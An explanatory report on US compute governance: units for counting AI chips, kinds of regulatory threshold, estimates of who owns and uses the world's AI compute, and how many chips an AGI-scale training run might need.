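# Compute governance in the United States and chip ownership thresholds for AGI

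## What compute governance is and how AI chips are counted

Compute governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by controlling the specialised chips it runs on. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Developers train a large model by processing huge amounts of data on thousands of chips at once, and they need more chips to run the finished model for its users. A government that knows who holds the chips therefore knows something about who could build the most capable systems, and if it can withhold chips, it has some influence over who does.

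Chip ownership matters for international agreements to slow or stop work on the most dangerous AI systems. If building those systems takes a very large number of chips, and only a few states and firms own that many, then perhaps only those few need to join, and everyone else can stay outside the agreement without much harm. Applying this argument requires an estimate of how many chips are needed and a standard unit for counting them.

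Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work. Authors define these terms differently, and estimates of how many chips AGI would take depend on the definition. For example, a definition that only requires a system to write software as well as a professional sets a lower bar than one that requires it to do any desk job.

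### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for governing AI through its hardware. It describes three ways governments can use control over compute. Visibility means seeing who is developing advanced AI, for instance through a registry of chips or a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs. Allocation means deciding who gets compute, by subsidising some projects and holding back others. Enforcement means making developers follow rules, by cutting off those who break them or by requiring chips that block risky training runs until several parties consent. The paper's nineteen authors, from OpenAI and several universities and policy institutes, disagree about which of the individual measures would be desirable.

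*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, finds that the international proposals depend on enforcement through the hardware itself, using tools such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. The review also finds that these tools do not yet exist in a usable form.

AI developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but chips are easier to govern. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They give no other input a "high" on any of them. Large numbers of chips draw a great deal of power and need heavy cooling, which makes the biggest sites hard to hide; one estimate they cite put the number of data centres in the class above 100 megawatts at only about 140 in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using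 it, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do with talent. Very few firms make the chips. Once a dataset or method is published, however, others can copy it easily and no authority can recall the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

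Compute governance also has a narrow target. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute where one of the lead authors worked. A scheme can therefore leave out games consoles and small university clusters, as the authors recommend.

Controlling chips mostly helps regulators control the making of large models, and does much less about models that already exist. A single copy runs on a small amount of hardware, so anyone who steals or downloads the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can run one where no regulator is looking. Some risky systems also need little compute. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example and say that other kinds of regulation will have to deal with it.

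### Operations, speed and time

"Compute" can mean the hardware or the amount of calculation a task takes, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Floating-point operations (FLOP) measure the amount of calculation, and each is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Operations per second (FLOP/s) measure the speed of a chip or cluster. Pistillo and colleagues compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s its speed.

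To get from chips to a training total, one needs two more quantities, the length of the run and the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in practice:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

The number of chips needed to perform a given amount of computation, measured in FLOP, depends on the deadline. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold President Biden set in a 2023 executive order, takes about 2.9 million chip-days. That is roughly 32,000 H100s for three months, or 8,000 for a year.

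### Turning different chips into one number

Because AI chips differ in speed, the research institute Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. For its public database, *AI Chip Sales*, it divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the figures for Amazon's and Huawei's chips. The last column below is calculated by division.

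| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips that make up 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | about 43,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about 0.67 | about 150,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 to 0.81 | 124,000 to 132,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.28 to 0.40 | 247,000 to 353,000 |

The Huawei rows are ranges because the published specifications disagree. Sources put the 910B anywhere from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so two governments that agree on the number of 910Bs could still differ by 40% on their total computing power. For the 910C, You and colleagues found no published 8-bit figure and assumed one.

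The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, rates chips in its own unit, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, whether calculated from its 16-bit peak (990 × 16) or its 8-bit peak (1,980 × 8).

With that figure anyone can translate a legal limit into chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send up to 26.9 million TPP a year to a single recipient without applying for a licence. Divide by 15,800 and the allowance is about 1,700 H100s. (The exception came in with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide framework for chip exports that is now defunct.)

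### Precision, memory and networking

Bit length, or precision, is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number it works on. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic less precise but faster. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a limit that specifies only operations per second is ambiguous. A peak of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit.

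Multiplying by bit length, as BIS does for TPP, removes most of the ambiguity. Epoch AI similarly says of its own unit that the choice of precision rarely changes how chips compare, because peak speed usually rises in proportion as bit length falls. Some important chips are exceptions. Nvidia's B300 performs roughly 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits, so its speed triples when bit length halves. A B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s when both are measured at 8 bits, but 3.8 when measured by TPP, because its TPP of 60,000 is based on the 4-bit rate. An exporter could therefore ship about 450 B300s under an allowance of 26.9 million TPP, but about 670 under an allowance of 1,700 8-bit H100-equivalents.

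Neither unit accounts for memory or networking, which is the larger omission. To answer a user, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. The think tank IFP notes that both exceed the US export threshold on TPP by the same factor of almost ten, yet the H200 is better at inference (running a trained model). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now allows case-by-case review of a chip bound for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

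H100-equivalents are a fair guide to who could train a large model, but a poor guide to how many copies of it they could then run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold over the year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Anyone counting in H100-equivalents would have missed much of that increase. The 4.6-fold figure uses a new index that Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built to include memory and the links between chips. H100-equivalents work better for training because raw calculation is usually the bottleneck there, and Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for that purpose.

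Until 2006, American officials rated computers for export by a formula called composite theoretical performance. They dropped it because, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it had not kept pace with computer design and rated cheap off-the-shelf systems as highly as specialised machines that mattered more to national security. The drafters of a chip agreement meant to last for decades should plan to change the unit it uses to measure computing power.

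### Five kinds of threshold

Lawmakers and treaty drafters set compute thresholds for at least five purposes. These thresholds look alike, so it is easy to use one for a purpose it cannot serve.

A **training threshold** is an amount of FLOP above which a training run is subject to regulation or a ban. Under the Biden order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers had to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Pistillo and colleagues defend training thresholds only as a filter that picks out models for a closer look, and they want a mechanism for updating them. A threshold does not measure how dangerous a model is. It also does not show how many chips the developer has, because a small cluster can reach the same total by running for longer.

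A **possession threshold** is a number of chips, or a cluster speed, above which the holder has duties. The same order set one at a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for a single cluster. Such a threshold misses renting, since a developer can own hardly any chips and train a leading model on someone else's. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute developers use from the compute they own. A count of chips also doesn't show what they are used for, since the same cluster might serve a chatbot one month and train its successor the next.

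An **export cap** limits the chips that sellers may send to a country or a buyer. It covers only new legal exports, so it leaves out chips already in the country, made there or smuggled in. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security rule of January 2026, shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments to American customers, so the permitted total doubles if American sales double.

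An **access threshold** is an amount of rented or remotely used compute above which a customer needs a licence. For example, a government might require a licence for any cloud customer who wants more than 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month. The January 2026 rule sets no such threshold for remote use, but it requires exporters to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. An access threshold does not cover developers who own their chips, and a customer can avoid it by splitting an order among several cloud companies unless those companies share information.

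The **participation threshold** is the chip holding above which an actor must join an agreement for the agreement to work. For example, if a ban on building superintelligence would succeed with every owner of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents inside it and fail if even one stayed out, the participation threshold would be 100,000. Officials can set the other four numbers by law. They can also write a participation threshold into a treaty, but whether it is right depends on how AI works and how states behave, and there may be no single right number. The closest concept in the technical literature is the "compute threshold" in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible and all of which inspectors must therefore verify. The paper does not specify a value for the threshold and excludes consumer graphics chips. Even a correct threshold for individual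 holders would miss undeclared chips, whose location or owner inspectors do not know, and small holders who pool their chips.

A number chosen for one purpose can be misleading when used for another. The old export exception had an annual allowance of 1,700 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, one year's allowance would take about 4.7 years to reach a 10²⁶ training threshold. But a buyer who received 1,700 H100s at the start of each year and ran them all on one model would reach the threshold in a little over two and a half years.

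## Who owns AI chips and who controls their use

To apply a possession or participation threshold, officials need to know how many chips exist and who has them. Chip makers and cloud companies disclose only part of this, so the best public figures are estimates. Most come from Epoch AI, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) also use its data.

### How many chips there are

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because cloud companies take weeks or months to install new chips. If the delay averages three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at that date, or about 12 million if it averages six.

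Epoch AI bases the sales total largely on company accounts. For Nvidia, it divides the company's reported AI chip revenue by prices from analysts and journalists to estimate the number of chips sold, then checks the result against Nvidia's occasional statements about shipments. Most of the 90% ranges run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. The figures for Nvidia are the most reliable, and those for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. The total leaves out smaller chip makers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired, though retirements matter little while the stock grows this fast.

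The total has risen a great deal since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions grow about 2.5-fold a year. Chip makers sold roughly 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, cumulative sales would have reached about 31 million by the end of June 2026 and 39 million by the end of September. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 very large data centres, with a combined 12 million or so H100-equivalents in July 2026. That was roughly 27% of the world's deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million, although the count includes some sites still under construction. A reasonable round figure for autumn 2026 is 40 million, so someone with 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold 0.25% of the world's AI compute.

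### Which companies own them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres. Google had the most, about 5 million H100-equivalents or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, made up almost 4 million of that, with an estimated range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

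Google's stock of AI chips has probably grown quickly in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter alone. That is half the TPU capacity Google had accumulated by the end of 2025, though Broadcom also planned to start selling some TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American holders. *Weekly*, a chip industry newsletter that relays figures from the New York Times, puts the amount at about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of China's computing power, at least on paper specifications. The estimate covers companies based in mainland China and does not indicate whether the government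 owns any of the chips. It excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Because it combines all Chinese buyers, it cannot be used to identify which firms would exceed a given threshold.

Epoch AI estimates each buyer's share of Nvidia's chips, starting from what Nvidia tells investors. Nvidia said that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to gauge each company's share, then checks them against the company's own spending. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11%. That would have meant that a falling proportion of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia's chips in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. A significant minority of the world's chips remains in a category called "Other", which includes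 smaller cloud companies.

### Which developers use them

Some of the leading AI developers own almost no chips. The table shows how much compute five of them had at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models, whoever owned it. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
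|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

These add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% to 51% of the compute in operation at the time. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that choose adverts and fill social media feeds, and many other uses.

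The estimate for OpenAI is well supported. The company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that power into a number of chips using the wattage of Nvidia's servers and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure depends on a weaker source, a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because it is difficult to work out how much of the parent company's compute goes to the laboratory.

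The table is already out of date. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

Cloud companies own nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic, which had around 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, even though SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the site's owner and Anthropic as its user.

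Google owns far more compute than Google DeepMind can use. About half of the company's AI computing goes to Google Cloud, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Google's own models, and some of the rest runs advertising and search. Anthropic is one of the outside customers, so Google's chips help train models that compete with its own.

### Four meanings of ownership

Saying that a company or country "has" a million chips can mean that it legally owns them, that they are on its territory, that its laws apply to them, or that it can decide what they compute. These four often do not coincide, though they do when Google DeepMind trains a model on Google's chips in the United States.

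Legal title can be hard to establish because a data-centre developer or outside investors may own a cluster jointly with the technology company that runs it, often through a company set up to hold that one asset. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives some of xAI's data centres and Meta's planned Hyperion site as examples. Epoch AI does not apply a strict legal test and generally credits the chips to the technology company. A treaty would need a more exact rule that adds together all holdings under common control. If a reporting threshold of 100,000 chips were based only on title, a firm with 300,000 could place them in six holding companies of 50,000 each and report nothing.

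Control over chips can also be divided between companies. Anthropic chooses what to run on Amazon's Indiana campus, but Amazon operates the buildings and could cut off the service. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its customers on its own chips, and OpenAI may have no right to use those chips for research instead. Counting them could increase OpenAI's compute total by up to roughly 25%. Epoch AI excludes them from OpenAI's total but includes the equivalent compute in Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it.

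Which companies exceed a threshold depends on whether it counts the chips they own or the chips they use. An agreement covering every company that owned more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have included Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the four largest owners listed by Epoch AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If the agreement had counted chips used instead, it would have covered OpenAI, almost certainly Google DeepMind and probably Anthropic. Meta's laboratory, with a central estimate of 996,000, would have been too close to the threshold to classify. Microsoft and Amazon might have fallen below it, but nobody outside those companies knows how much compute their in-house laboratories use.

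### National shares

Countries' shares of AI compute are usually measured by where the chips are located. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is rising. It was 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of computing power is lower because it depends more on slower chips.

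The 72% for the United States counts chips located there, whoever owns them, while the 71% for the five hyperscalers counts their chips everywhere, including those in their data centres abroad.

China's two figures, 5% and 10%, also measure different things. The lower one counts chips that sellers supplied to Chinese companies up to the end of 2025, and the higher one counts those that ended up in China. Smuggling could explain much of the gap, if the customs records Epoch AI uses to locate chips include smuggled ones. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding those to the 1.16 million gives 1.82 million, or about 9% of the world total at that date.

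The national figures are less reliable than the company figures because there is less to check them against. Nvidia tells its investors how much of its revenue comes from its largest customers, and those customers publish their capital spending, so comparing the two tends to reveal errors. The national figures come from tracking shipments out of Taiwan, where factories package nearly all advanced AI chips. Customs records show where a shipment goes next, which may not be where it stays. Two countries' records can also disagree. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

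Researchers can also add up known data centres, but they know of only a minority. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes 75% of the total performance in a 2025 dataset to the United States and 15% to China, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. Federal Reserve staff treat their figures for China as lower bounds because little information comes out of the country. A list of sites also does not show who uses them, since customers in other countries can reach many of them through the cloud.

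Despite these uncertainties, the United States clearly ranks ahead of China. About seven times as much compute is located in the United States, a bigger gap than any plausible error. The uncertainty matters more for other countries. The remaining 18% of 40 million is about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for 70 countries to hold 100,000 each. The customs data are a poor guide to whether a particular middle-sized country is above or below such a threshold.

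Counting chips by jurisdiction, meaning a government's legal power over chips or the people who run them, gives another set of totals. A government can regulate the data centres on its territory and give orders to companies based there about chips they hold elsewhere. American export law also still applies to many American-designed chips after they leave the country. Several governments can therefore have jurisdiction over the same chip, so national shares counted this way add up to more than 100%.

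Counts of chips by location and by use can differ widely, as a stockpile in Hong Kong shows. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there in November 2026, awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), a newsletter article that relays Reuters. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved imports on a large scale. The stockpile holds about half as much compute as all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Counting it by location requires deciding whether Hong Kong is part of China for this purpose, while a count by use would exclude it until the chips were running.

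### A hard case: rented chips in Malaysia

Suppose a developer headquartered in China rents 60,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre from a Singaporean operator and owns another 30,000 H100-equivalents at home. Suppose also that an agreement imposes duties on anyone with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents.

| What the agreement counts | Who is above 50,000 | What happens to the developer |
|---|---|---|
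| Legal title | The Singaporean operator | It owns 30,000, so it has no duties |
| Physical location | Malaysia, because the chips are there | Only the 30,000 chips at home count towards China |
| Legal jurisdiction | Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, each with some legal power over the chips | China can give it orders, but does not control the data centre |
| Power to use | The developer, with 90,000 | It has duties |

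Small changes to the deal alter the result. If the developer rented 20,000 chips from each of three operators that owned no others, nobody would be above the threshold in a count by title, although the developer could still use 90,000 chips. If the original operator rented its 60,000 chips to a hundred small customers instead, a count by title would still cover it, even though none of the customers could train a large model. And if the developer signed the contract through a Singaporean subsidiary, the paperwork would show one Singaporean company renting from another. The inspectors would have to identify the parent company before they could count the chips as Chinese use.

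Epoch AI's databases would not show this developer's rented compute as Chinese either. The owners data would list the chips under "Other", and the import data would assign them to Malaysia if customs records tracked them correctly. The users data would omit them because that project began with the largest American developers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*. The published Chinese totals are therefore a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers can use.

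Chinese customers do use cloud compute outside China. As of April 2026, US export controls generally allowed this, subject to limits on the end use and checks against sanctions lists, according to Epoch AI. A US rule of November 2026 now addresses remote access. In December, Marinero (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA AI Chips And The Two Corridors That Remain Open* that this route was still open but had become more expensive and riskier, but gave no reliable measure of how much compute passes through it.

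An agreement could count chips by both ownership and use, which would cover both the operator and the developer but count the same 60,000 chips twice. Double counting does no harm if the duty is to report, since inspectors could compare the two reports on one cluster. But it would distort national quotas, because the chips would use up part of both Singapore's allowance and China's.

The developer decides what the chips compute, but the operator can switch them off. If Singapore had joined an agreement and China had not, the Singaporean government could order the operator to end the contract, and the developer would have only its 30,000 chips at home.

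## How many chips it takes to build AGI

Nobody knows how much computation AGI will take, and forecasters disagree widely about the size of the training run. To estimate the number of chips, they assume a size for the run, divide it by the computation one chip can do in the time available, and add the chips a developer needs for other work.

### From a training run to a number of chips

The formula for a training total can be rearranged to give the number of chips:

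number of chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training)

An H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per day, if we round its 16-bit peak to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and again assume it runs at 40% of peak. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, an earlier record holder, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. At that rate, the training would need about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, or 40,000 for a year.

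The largest known training run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, puts the run at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 145,000 | 40,000 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | 272,000 | 75,000 |

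Many chip owners could do an Astra-sized run. The 272,000 chips are about 0.7% of the world's stock, and a holder of 100,000 could do the same run in nine months. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and could finish it in under three weeks. Sixteen H100s, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would allow in an unmonitored facility, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 4,700 years to match Astra.

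These numbers depend on the assumptions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If OpenAI trained Astra in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, 136,000 chips would have been enough to train it in 100 days.

Reinforcement learning increases the number of chips needed. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to write long answers during this training, and the chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that two Chinese developers achieved 15% to 35% of peak performance in ordinary training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. If half the operations in an Astra-sized run were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak, and the rest ran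 at 40%, the run would take 680,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 272,000.

A developer short of chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times, and does not expect training times to keep growing for many more years. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer that commits to a five-year run will probably lose to one that starts three years later with better ones.

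The record is also uncertain, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training compute. Some models near the frontier seem to have needed much less than Astra. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. That is about a tenth of what Astra took, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. Vladimir Nesov replied in the discussion that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, some models that advanced the state of the art apparently stayed within that amount.

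### The computing around the final run

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of a developer's computing power. Researchers first run experiments of various sizes to find out which ideas work. They also train models they never release, and use existing models to write training material, known as synthetic data, for new ones.

Denain and Wu estimated how much of the compute budget for research and development (R&D) goes on the final training runs of released models. At OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. The share was 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax's share is the least certain because about 40% of its training total comes from one video model, which could have cost anything from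 $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%.

Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, which differ from shares of operations because chips spend more time idle during experiments than in a final run. Spending is the better measure for counting chips, since a developer has to pay for idle chips as well as busy ones.

Developers also need chips to serve their customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference in 2025. In 2024, a larger share went to R&D.

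These proportions can be used to estimate the whole fleet behind an Astra-sized model. The final run takes about 27 million chip-days. If that is a tenth of the compute used for R&D in a year, the year's R&D takes 270 million chip-days, or about 750,000 H100s running all year. Serving customers would take another 750,000, for a total of 1.5 million. That is more than five times the number needed for the final run alone, and close to the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At MiniMax's proportion, R&D would take about 330,000 H100s. A government project with no customers wouldn't need the half used for inference, but it also wouldn't have the revenue.

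Developers are reluctant to use too large a share of their chips for one training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time. He said that using around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company needed them for customers and experiments.

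The way a company divides its chips among different uses would probably change as AI systems took over more of the research. AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI automating AI research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) guessed how a leading company in that scenario would use its chips.

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
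| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Dean's estimate for 2024 is hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. Part of the difference arises because Dean's training runs include attempts that never led to a release. But Dean describes the split as a best guess, while Denain and Wu worked from spending figures, so theirs is the better guide to 2024. Dean's forecast for 2027 is useful for its reasoning, which is that once a company can run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, it has more ideas than it has chips to test them on. In Dean's scenario, the company therefore uses almost six times as much compute on experiments as on the AI researchers that design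 them.

### Estimates of the computation AGI needs

One way to estimate the computation AGI requires is to compare training an AI system with natural processes, as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy did. If the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a billion seconds, or roughly the first 30 years of life. Cotra put the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to intermediate estimates of how much computation it would take to train a neural network comparable to the brain.

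Training GPT-6 Astra took about 940 times the lifetime figure, so present methods learn less efficiently than people do. But if Cotra's figure for the brain is about right, human-level learning is possible in principle with 10²⁴ operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in five years. In that case, no law of nature requires AGI to always take a very large number of chips. Nobody knows how to train a model that efficiently, though, and the lifetime figure ignores whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand.

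Another method is to extrapolate from current models. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Extending this trend to a predicted date for AGI gives an estimate of the size of the training run. Starting from Astra, the largest run would reach about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2027 and 2 × 10²⁹ in January 2030.

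This method estimates what the richest developers will probably spend by the time AGI arrives, which may be much more than AGI requires. The trend may also be slowing. Astra's run was less than twice the size of Grok 4's, although Grok 4 came out more than a year earlier. If runs had grown fivefold a year, Astra's would have been over six times as large as Grok 4's. A developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it.

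In Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, the leading company finishes a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026 and one of 2 × 10²⁸ by early 2027, when AI becomes better at coding than any person. Two more rounds of 10²⁸ each bring the total to 4 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2027, when the scenario reaches superintelligence. Dean's forecast of the world's chip stock, 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, has held up well, but the forecast of training runs has not, at least on public evidence. Astra, released seven months after the 4 × 10²⁷ run was due to finish, used less than a quarter as much compute.

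The AI Futures Project's later forecasts use "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computation, rather than a fixed FLOP requirement. They estimate how much is needed for AGI-like milestones by extrapolating from current performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", meaning that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of its methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up human programmers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that speed-up at twofold and thought an automated coder would correspond to about twentyfold. The gain over unaided work would have to grow from 100% to 1,900%, which takes a little over four doublings. At five months per doubling, it would reach that level in May 2028.

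The three forecasters are colleagues who use the same model, but they still disagreed about the date once they had taken everything into account. For their milestone, which covers only coding, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. If training runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run would be over 30 times bigger on Lifland's date than on Kokotajlo's.

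By November, the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had moved much closer together. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to outdo top experts at virtually everything, a higher bar than AGI, before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

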